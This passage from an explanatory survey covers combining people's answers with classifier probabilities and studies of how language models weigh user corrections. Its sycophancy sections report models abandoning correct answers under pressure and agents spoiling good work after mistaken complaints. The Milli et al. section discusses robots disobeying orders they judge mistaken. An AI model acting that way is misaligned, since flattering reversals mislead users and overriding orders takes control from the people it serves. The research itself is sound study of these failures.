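| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

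Letting people change the concepts therefore added at most one point over only showing them. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. In the sparrow task, the rest got 86% right, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the label. But this comparison excludes inactive people from only one group, so those who remained in that group may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding inactive people made no similar difference in the email task, which makes motivation less likely to explain the whole gain but does not rule it out.

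People were more likely to change wrong concept values than right ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, and were no more accurate on the emails where they intervened. In both tasks, people who used the controls rated the model's ability to outperform a novice lower than people who saw only its label did.

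### Redirecting a classifier's attention

People can also guide an image classifier by choosing which parts of an image it uses. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) used a bird classifier that compares small squares of a photograph with squares from training photographs. Users could choose which squares it compared and get a new prediction. Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the original prediction was right. Half of the original predictions were wrong.

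People were right 72.7% of the time with a fixed prediction and explanation, and 73.6% when they could redirect the classifier. The difference was not statistically significant. Being able to redirect the classifier did not help people catch its mistakes either. They rejected 59.4% of wrong predictions when they could redirect it and 60.1% when they could not.

This may be because people took a repeated answer as confirmation. After they redirected the classifier, they rejected its original wrong prediction 65.4% of the time if it switched to the right species, but only 52.6% of the time if it kept the wrong one. A classifier can repeat the same mistake whichever part of the image it uses, so a tool should not present an unchanged answer as evidence that the answer is right.

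### Why some corrections help more

Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) found much larger gains when they let users of a document recommendation system edit the concepts it used to describe their interests. Furby and colleagues report that these edits improved recommendation accuracy by 20% to 47% compared with the original concepts.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The recommender's gain is the difference between its output before and after an edit, whereas the sparrow and attention studies measured decisions by people who could ignore the model's output. A builder whose software acts directly on the corrected prediction should measure that prediction. If a person makes the final decision, the builder should measure that decision and include a group that can see the concepts but not change them.

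The users also differed in what they could contribute. People who edit their own interests give the recommender information it could not get elsewhere. In the sparrow task, as with the earlier bird identifiers, people could report a visible feature and leave the species to the model. A dermatologist who can recognise a plaque can usually judge the whole growth too, so correcting the concept and reading the model's new diagnosis may add little. The email task had a similar problem, because people already had some idea of what a fraudulent email looks like, and "time pressure" is a matter of judgement.

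Concept corrections are therefore most promising when users can judge the concepts much more easily than the label, and when the model makes enough mistakes for corrections to improve its accuracy. The builder also has to get people to correct concepts. Six switches are easier to use than a scrolling list of 22 sliders, but a third of people ignored even the switches. A system could instead use the selection methods described earlier to ask about the one concept most likely to change the label. Participants in the user studies had to find the errors themselves, so the results do not show how much such a question would help.

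## Combining a person's answer with the model's probabilities

Once a person has answered, the system has to weigh the answer against the model's prediction. It can always use the person's answer, as KnowNo and most concept bottleneck models do. It can use whichever is more likely to be right on that case, which is the rule for deferral. Or it can combine the two as pieces of evidence, as the bird app at the start did. Language models weigh a user's statement informally while generating the next answer, but a developer using a classifier can apply an explicit rule.

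### The rule and a worked example

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, derive such a rule for a person who gives a label without saying how sure they are. They start from Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(label | person's answer, model's output) ∝ P(person's answer | label, model's output) × P(label | model's output)

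The first factor on the right is hard to measure, because it could be different for every output the model can give. The paper therefore assumes *conditional independence*: among cases with the same true label, the person's answer is unrelated to the model's output. If the person answers *i*, the probability of label *j* becomes

C(i, j) × m(j) / Σ C(i, k) × m(k),

where *m*(*j*) is the model's calibrated probability for label *j*, and *C*(*i*, *j*) is how often this person answers *i* when the true label is *j*. The sum runs over all labels *k*. The table of *C* values is the person's *confusion matrix*.

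Suppose there are three labels, and a person answers "label 2". The person gives this answer 90% of the time when label 2 is true and 5% of the time when either of the others is. If the model's probabilities for the three labels are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, multiplying each by the matching rate gives 0.035, 0.180 and 0.005. Dividing these by their total of 0.22 gives 0.16, 0.82 and 0.02, so the person's label becomes the most probable. If the model's probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the same steps give 0.63, 0.36 and 0.01, and the model's first choice, label 1, remains the most probable.

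The person's answer is 18 times as likely if the true label is 2 as it is if the true label is 1 (0.90/0.05). The combined result therefore favours label 1 over label 2 only if the model gives label 1 more than 18 times the probability of label 2. That ratio is 3.5 in the first case, so the person's answer stands, and about 32 in the second, so the model's does.

The three policies can give different answers for the same person, who is right 90% of the time and has said "label 2":

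| Model's probabilities for labels 1, 2 and 3 | Person always wins | More reliable party wins | Both count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 2 (82%) |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 1 (63%) |
| 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 2 (58%) |
| 0.85, 0.01, 0.14 | 2 | 2 | 1 (73%) |

In the last two rows, the rule gives a different result from the second policy because the rule also uses the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. Label 2 clearly had the model's second-highest probability in the third row, but its probability was close to zero in the fourth.

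The rule can also pick a label that neither the person nor the model chose. Suppose a person says "dog" for 80% of dogs, 60% of wolves and 5% of bears, and the model gives an image probabilities of 0.50 for bear, 0.45 for wolf and 0.05 for dog. If the person says "dog" for that image, the combined probability of a wolf is 81%.

### How much it helped

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of images that online workers had already labelled. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small images in ten classes. ImageNet-16H has images in 16 classes, with noise added to make them harder to classify. For each image, the researchers drew one worker's label at random, so the confusion matrix describes a typical worker rather than a particular one.

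On CIFAR-10H, people misclassified 4.6% of images, the network 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On the least noisy ImageNet-16H images, the error rates were 10.0% for people, 11.1% for the network and 6.6% for the combination. For one of these images, the person said "dog" and the network gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combined probability of "bear", the right answer, was 0.74.

Most of the gain came from the network's probabilities. When the researchers kept only the network's top label and gave it its own confusion matrix, the combined error on CIFAR-10H was 4.7%, no better than people alone. Combining two labels without probabilities helps little when they disagree, because a weighted vote between two parties always goes to the one with more weight.

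Ten labelled cases were enough for the combination to beat both the person and the network, although a confusion matrix for ten classes has 100 entries and would normally take a lot of data to estimate. The researchers first assumed that the person was as accurate as the network had been on its training images, then adjusted that assumption using past cases. They calibrated the network by *temperature scaling*, which fits a single number that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. Ten cases are about one per class, so at that point the matrix still mostly reflects the initial assumption. A builder whose users are much less accurate than the model should collect more cases.

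The paper also gives a version that estimates the confusion matrix and the calibration without true labels, using only people's answers and the network's probabilities. This version needs more answers from people.

### Overconfident models outweigh the person

The rule depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the correct probabilities for labels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but an overconfident network gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The system then picks label 1, although combining the correct probabilities with the person's answer gives label 2 an 82% chance of being right.

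Kerrigan and colleagues showed the effect by rescaling one network's probabilities, which changed its confidence but not its answers. The combined error approached the network's own error as the network became more overconfident, and the person's error as it became more underconfident. The combined error was lower when the network was calibrated than at either extreme.

The paper's appendix compares raw and calibrated probabilities at all four noise levels of ImageNet-16H, averaging over 25 runs. At the lowest noise level, the combined error it reports is slightly lower than the 6.6% above.

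| Image noise | Person's error | Network's error | Combined, raw probabilities | Combined, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.0% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Second | 14.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Third | 23.0% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Highest | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 19.6% |

Calibration helped at every noise level except the highest. The table also shows that people's answers help less when people are much less accurate than the network. At the highest noise level, people were wrong nearly twice as often as the network, and their answers removed only about a ninth of its errors, compared with nearly half at the lowest level.

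### When the two make the same mistakes

Conditional independence fails if some images are hard for both the person and the network. Both may misclassify a blurred photograph of a bear as a dog, so when both answers are "dog", the second adds less evidence than the rule assumes.

Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much the person's label revealed about the network's label once the true label was known, with zero meaning independence. The result was 0.03 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10H, and on ImageNet-16H it rose from 0.12 to 0.36 as the images got noisier. The independence assumption was therefore nearly right for the easier images and less accurate for the harder ones, where a system is most likely to ask for help.

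In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated the correlation between a person and a network instead of assuming the two are independent. In the ImageNet-16H data (28,997 answers from 145 people), the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network therefore often adds more to one person's answer than a second person would, even if the network is somewhat less accurate. This advantage disappears when one is much more accurate than the other.

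Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to mark each answer as low, medium or high confidence. On the noisiest images, using these marks raised the combined accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%. Ignoring the networks' probabilities lowered it to 70.1%. Asking for confidence adds little work to a query, but the gain here was small.

Correlation also matters when a system can consult several experts, because the second expert may repeat the first one's mistakes. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, model the correlation among experts and use it to estimate whether another opinion is worth requesting. In tests on two medical problems and the same two image sets, this substantially reduced the number of expert opinions needed while keeping accuracy high.

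A builder with plenty of records can use logistic regression, a simpler option that learns from past cases how much weight to give each input. Kerrigan and colleagues show that their rule is a special case of it. Logistic regression did better than the rule on ImageNet-16H once it had several hundred labelled cases, but worse on CIFAR-10H.

### When the person has already seen the model's answer

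The independence assumption can fail completely if the person sees the model's answer before giving their own. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which rule for combining two reports is right under different assumptions about how the reports arise. If two sources each give a probability of 0.80 to a claim whose prior probability was 0.50, the combined probability is 0.94 when their evidence is independent, but still 0.80 when the second source only repeats the first.

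Most people fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a model is 80% confident that a post breaks the rules, and a moderator working alone is right 80% of the time. If the moderator agrees without having seen the model's answer, the probability that the post breaks the rules rises to 94%. If the moderator instead sees the model's answer first, and confirms 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, agreement raises the probability only to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or 86%. A system that still uses the confusion matrix measured when the moderator worked alone will report 94%.

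The simplest remedy is to collect the person's answer before showing the model's. If the person has to see the model's answer, as when correcting it, the builder should measure how often people confirm its right answers and its wrong ones.

A second kind of double-counting can occur when the person gives a probability instead of a label. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A model that has analysed a scan and a doctor who has examined the patient each put the probability at 20%. Both figures already include the 1% base rate, and each finding has raised it a long way. In terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), the correct combination for independent evidence is

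combined odds = model's odds × doctor's odds × (1 − base rate) / base rate.

This gives odds of 0.25 × 0.25 × 99, or about 6.2, which is a probability of 86%. Leaving out the factor of 99 counts the low base rate twice and gives only 6%. A confusion matrix avoids this problem because it records how often people give each answer for each true label, whatever the base rate.

Averaging is right when each report covers a different possibility and only one of them applies. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim about Cambridge has a probability of 0.30 for one city and 0.80 for the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall probability is the average, 0.55. Multiplying the odds would give 0.63.

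The paper proves that averaging and multiplying always give results on the same side of 0.5, so a test that counts only right and wrong yes-or-no answers cannot show which method is better. The choice still matters when a system must decide whether to ask for help. With the failing robot's threshold of 0.59, a system would act at 0.63 and ask at 0.55.

### What happens to calibration

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when the model and the person are each well calibrated, their combination keeps the model's calibration but generally loses the person's.

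For example, the earlier moderator is right on 95% of posts in a regional slang and 75% of the rest, but the confusion matrix contains only the average, 85%. When the model is undecided at 0.50, the combined probability that the moderator's answer is right is therefore 0.85, whether or not the post is in slang. This is calibrated across all the posts on which the model was undecided, but it is too low for those in slang and too high for the others. The moderator may well have been surer about the slang posts, but a label alone does not convey that.

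In the paper's simulations, combining the model's probabilities with one label from the person gave a calibration error of zero across the model's groups. Across the person's groups, the error was 0.09 when the person's and the model's information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent. The paper suggests collecting several answers from the person or calibrating the model on the groups that the person distinguishes.

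The proof that the confusion-matrix rule preserves the model's calibration assumes conditional independence. Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that this assumption can fail badly when the model is very good. Suppose a model has extracted all the information in a photograph, and its probability of 0.80 is exactly right. A person who has only the same photograph can't add any, but the rule still counts their agreement as new evidence and raises the probability, perhaps to 0.94.

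This suggests that better calibration should reliably help only when the person has different information from the model. In the paper's test on ImageNet-16H, where people and the network used the same images, the best-calibrated version of the network never gave the most accurate combination. A second test used photographs of skin lesions, with small classifiers in place of people. The best-calibrated network gave the most accurate combination when the simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated version did when the simulated person was a copy of the network.

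These results are consistent with the 2021 experiments, in which calibration helped. Correcting an overconfident network usually helps, but the temperature that best calibrates the network alone may not be the best one for combining its probabilities with a person's answer. A builder should therefore choose the temperature that gives the lowest combined error on past cases that include people's answers.

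### No fixed rule is safe everywhere

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining a person's predictions with a model's is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two, unless the builder knows more about how their predictions relate.

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which two or more parties each give a calibrated probability, and a deterministic rule turns those probabilities into an answer. If the rule is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible situation, it must always follow the same party, except when that party's probability is exactly 0.5 or another party's is exactly 0 or 1.

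An example shows how two calibrated parties can mislead a sensible rule. Suppose a model and a moderator each estimate the probability that a post breaks the rules, and the system removes the post if the average is above 0.5:

| Posts | Model's probability | Moderator's probability | Posts that break the rules | System's decision | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | Remove | 90 |
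| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | Remove | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | Remove | 0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 | Keep | 20 |

The model and the moderator are both calibrated. Of the 100 posts that the model gives a 0.9 probability of breaking the rules, 90 do, and of the 50 it gives 0.4, 20 do. The same is true of the moderator. Each alone would get 120 of the 150 posts right, but averaging their probabilities gets only 110 right. Multiplying the odds or following the more confident party also gets 110.

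The person's confidence and the model's confidence mean something different when the two disagree. A builder with records of both sets of answers could find that the disputed posts never break the rules, in which case keeping those posts would get 130 right.

The theorem shows that every combination rule fails in some situation, but a rule may still work well in a particular product. Peng and colleagues say a combination can be reliable if the parties are independent, which the confusion-matrix rule assumes, or if there is data on how their answers relate, which learned deferral uses. Since independence is hard to guarantee between a person and a model, they recommend collecting the data.

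The exception for certainty suggests another arrangement, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. But the guarantee requires complete certainty, and a party that is 95% confident across all cases may be much less reliable in the cases where the two disagree.

### Orders instead of labels

A person's order is evidence of what they want, but it may be mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences.

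In their model, the person knows how much each feature of an action matters to them, but the robot does not. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. The person makes mistakes, but is more likely to order better actions:

P(order) ∝ exp(value of the action / β)

If *β* is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best action. If it is very large, the orders are almost random.

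Suppose a travel assistant has made many bookings for a user and estimates a 95% chance that the user prefers cheap flights to direct ones. Past users ordered the kind of flight they preferred 90% of the time. The user now orders an expensive direct flight. This lowers the chance that the user prefers cheap flights to 0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), or 68%. If booking the wrong flight is equally bad in either direction, the assistant does better on average by booking the cheap flight.

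Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot that infers the person's preferences from their orders never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does better unless the person always orders the best action. This advantage comes from disobedience, because a robot that follows every order can do no better than the orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the advantage over obedience was eventually larger with people who made more mistakes, but the robots learned more slowly from them because their orders were less informative.

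This reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, the user may have ordered the expensive flight because it arrives in time for a wedding. If the assistant's model includes only price and number of stops, the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books a flight that arrives too late. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed.

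Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made robots more obedient, because they allowed more explanations for an order that looked odd, but the robots still eventually did better than robots that always obeyed. A builder who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

The robot may also be wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. This error can change what the theoretically best robot does, but it does not affect a simpler robot that ignores prior beliefs and picks the preferences that make the orders so far most likely. The simpler robot is also at least as likely to follow a person's first order as any other robot that infers preferences.

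The robot can use that property to detect features missing from its model. It obeys the first ten orders and calculates, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it received. With a complete model, it should nearly always have obeyed. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when none were.

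Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now builders should err on the side of obedience. Their results come from proofs and simulated people, and their robot can only obey or disobey. With a 68% chance that the order was a slip, a real assistant could instead ask the user to confirm the expensive flight, and the user could mention the wedding.

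## How language models weigh what people tell them

A language model receives a user's correction as more text in the conversation, and its weights, which were set in training, determine how much that text changes the next answer. The model has no explicit rule for weighing the user's answer against its own and no table of how often the user is right. A builder can influence the correction's effect by changing the text around it, but can only find out how strong the effect is by testing.

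*In-context updating* means that a model revises its answer because of information in the conversation. Guidance can't work without it. One way it goes wrong is *sycophancy*, in which the model adopts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch, and the user says it is wrong. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) calls it a *false reversal* if the agent breaks a working patch while trying to satisfy the user, and a *missed correction* if the agent leaves a real bug in place.

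A test that challenges only right answers favors models that never change their answers, because it cannot detect missed corrections. Suppose a fuller test challenges 50 right answers with false claims and 50 wrong answers with true ones. One model gives up 20 of its right answers but accepts 45 of the true corrections, so it ends with 75 right answers. A second model never changes an answer and ends with 50. A test that challenged only the 50 right answers would give the second model 100% and the first, more useful model 60%.

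### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models defer to users in particular or to claims in general. They gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and kept the questions that the models answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong answer that another language model had picked as most plausible.

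Only the source of the claim changed. In one version the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and then the wrong option. In others the user attributed the claim to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources, or a lookup tool returned it.

All of these sources changed some answers. Credible sources such as professors and textbooks changed them far more often than the user's own belief did, and the user's belief changed them more often than a friend's. Models also followed a source more often as the accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. The lookup tool was among the strongest influences, but for most models a user's report of the tool's result had nearly as much effect.

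The researchers then had the user and a more credible source support different wrong answers in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer sided with the credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

A final test varied who would see the answer. One version of the prompt said that the user would see it and might respond, and the other said that only an independent grader would see it. Both said that the score depended only on being right. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both versions. The models could answer questions about who would see the reply, and could use that fact in a separate task where it affected their points, so they had not missed the instruction.

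### Models that resist users also resist experts

To include cases where updating helps, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had answered wrongly, paired with a claim for the right answer. These made up half of the set. The two Claude models differed greatly:

| | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

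Opus 5 looks much better on the user's claims alone, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the claims from credible sources, including true ones. These figures do not show which model ended up with more right answers, because a model that adopted every claim and a model that adopted none would both finish with half right.

It can be reasonable for a model to adopt few of the claims people make if it is already confident. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support for the claim at the time, even if the claim turns out to be false. For example, a model that is 80% sure of one of two options should switch if an independent source with 90% accuracy picks the other, because that option then has a 69% chance of being right. If the model were 99% sure, it should keep its original choice.

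Differences in confidence could therefore explain why some models resist everyone. To rule this out, the researchers compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy. The measures reduced adoption of the user's claims and the credible source's claims together, with a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two small open models.

### Removing a thousand weights

The researchers also looked for a shared cause inside the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

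1. They collected 512 cases in which the model gave up a right answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
2. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those bad answers would become if the weight were zero.
3. They protected weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in every ten million.

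The share of right answers that Llama gave up under this kind of pressure fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's share fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on general tests stayed close to the original, although Qwen lost 3.6 percentage points on one broad knowledge test.

None of the 512 cases involved an expert, a textbook or a true claim, yet the models also became less responsive to those. The table gives the average shift towards the claimed answer in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's probability:

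| Model and claim | Original shift | Shift after removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, user's false claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama, reliable source's true claim | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen, user's false claim | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen, reliable source's true claim | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, the change weakened useful updating more than it weakened sycophancy. After the change, a user's false claim still multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 38, down from about 270.

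When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30% to 39% of the chosen weights were the same as before. Two selections based on different examples of sycophancy shared 70% to 85%, and a selection based on recalling facts shared about 1%. The two behaviours therefore rely on only some of the same weights, so training might be able to reduce one without the other. Both models are small, and the experiment requires access to the weights, so it does not show whether frontier models work the same way.

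### Approval or too much weight on assertions

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that training teaches models to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which people and automated raters preferred responses that agreed with the user, so training on such ratings rewards agreement. Their own explanation is that models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight.

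The effects of other sources, stated accuracy and private grading favour the second explanation, but some of the paper's results fit the first. An unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend. Statements such as "I'd be pleased if you said", followed by the wrong option, made Llama give up 57.7% of its right answers, about as many as statements of belief or doubt did. They made Qwen give up 73.6%, more than statements of belief or doubt did. A wish is not evidence about a fact, so a model that only overweighted evidence should ignore it. But the two small models may instead be responding to any mention of an option.

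The explanations are also compatible. Training for approval could have taught models to rely too heavily on what users assert, and they could keep doing so even when no user will see the answer. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise of users' work or agreement with their moral views, so a builder can't assume that one remedy will work for every behavior called sycophancy.

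### How far the updates are from Bayes' rule

If a source's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule determines how far its advice should move a model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictitious second language model, along with that model's accuracy, and answered again. The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities of the two options and calibrated it beforehand.

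When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much as it should have. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, to 36%, it would switch.

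With two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have changed nothing.

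Opposing advice changed 39% of Gemma's answers when its first answer was visible to it, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. With no advice, seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points above the ideal. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another language model.

In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier answer is visible, so the two biases partly offset each other. The final confidence may look reasonable on average, even though the model has overvalued both its own answer and the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o also showed both biases. These are older models, and the advice came from another AI, so the factor of 2.58 may not hold for a current model or a human adviser.

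Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain the results, because it should also make models give too much weight to agreement. Sycophancy also can't explain why a model is more likely to keep an answer when it can see that answer.

### "You are wrong" and "the answer is Paris"

When users object to a model's answer, they can offer a replacement or just complain. To separate the two, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and varied only the user's next message. Before that message, the model had answered 81 questions wrongly and 119 correctly.

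| User's message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

When the user objected without offering another answer, the model gave up 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. When the user stated an answer, the model followed right and wrong ones at similar rates. It corrected 70% of its errors when given the right answer and gave up 65% of its right answers when given a wrong one. In 15 cases, the model appeared to give up a right answer after the user objected and supplied the right answer, but at least 12 of these are scoring errors.

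All 81 answers were still wrong after the question was asked a second time. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them. Neither starting a new chat nor letting the model abstain corrected any. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

Pushback can also make some confidence scores less useful. In Tran's experiment, the probability of the answer's text initially ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time. After the user objected and offered a wrong answer, that fell to 63%. A different score, based on asking the model whether its own answer was true, stayed at about 85%. A builder who uses a confidence score to decide whether to ask another question should therefore also test it on answers given after an objection.

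### Room to reconsider

An objection that gives no reasons does less harm if the model can work through the problem before answering again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a short or long reply before giving its final answer.

| Model and questions | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
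|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

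Longer replies helped mostly by correcting more wrong answers. However, the models gave their first answers without writing any reasoning, so some of the improvement may come simply from reasoning. A developer could get that part of the improvement without an objection by letting the model reason before its first answer.

Whether an objection helps overall depends on how accurate the model already is. If its accuracy is *a*, it loses a share *k* of its right answers and repairs a share *c* of its wrong ones, then

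change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k,

and the objection helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies on academic subjects, this break-even accuracy is 76%, and its actual accuracy was 66%. For OLMo-2 7B on school science, the break-even point was 74.2% and its accuracy was 76.6%, so objections slightly lowered its accuracy. The more accurate a model is, the more it has to lose from an automatic "Are you sure?"

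Tran may have found so few repairs partly because many of the user's messages asked for a brief answer. The type of question probably matters too. Reasoning can uncover a mistake in a calculation, but it is less likely to supply a name the model does not know.

### Telling a model to stand firm

The easiest remedy is an instruction, but it can also make a model much less accurate on ordinary questions. Shapira and colleagues told models to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing. Llama then gave up 21.8% of its right answers under pressure, down from 57.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary trivia questions with no user claim in them fell from 62.4% to 37.2%. Qwen became only slightly more resistant, and its trivia accuracy fell from 39.6% to 22.4%.

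A model can also respond to a false claim by becoming uncertain instead of agreeing with it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao models 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on real searches, with "uncertain" allowed as an answer. When the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain", so a test that counted only wrong answers would miss most of the right answers it abandoned.

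Liu and colleagues then added an instruction to judge the facts independently. This raised Qwen's share of right answers by up to 7.2 percentage points, but did not raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's. Given the instruction with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek and Doubao changed many right answers to "uncertain". Turning reasoning on made all three models less likely to change a right answer to "uncertain", but more likely to adopt the user's false belief when they had been uncertain to begin with.

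Changing a model's activations to protect its right answers can also stop it from correcting wrong ones, as a strict instruction can. In a test where Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, Lee found a change that cut the share of right answers that became wrong from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers that were corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not improve. Applying the change only when the first answer was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Using the best available estimate of whether the first answer was right to decide when to apply it raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

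### Writing down the evidence before the complaint

Bui's method has the agent assess its work before it reads the user's reply. The agent privately lists its main claims, its confidence in each and any check that supports it, such as a passing test. When a complaint arrives, the agent finds the claim it concerns and follows this rule:

| Recorded confidence | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
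|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported problem, and revise only if the check finds an error |
| Below 50% | Ask one clarifying question | Fix the part in question |

This resembles the earlier advice to collect a person's answer before showing them the model's.

In one test, five of Google's Gemini models each reviewed 20 finished reports and calculations. Fifteen were good and received a mistaken complaint, and five had a flaw and received a valid correction. The totals across the five models were:

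| When the agent recorded its claims | Good drafts spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts fixed (of 25) | All drafts acceptable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 | 24 | 58% |
| After reading the complaint | 34 | 24 | 65% |
| Before reading the complaint | 9 | 23 | 89% |

The agents used the same kind of list and the same rule whether they recorded their claims before or after the complaint, so most of the gain came from the timing. In a review of code patches, a bare complaint lowered the agents' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. Recording claims before the complaint reduced false reversals in that review from 12.2% to 0.02%. Neither the list nor the rule worked well alone.

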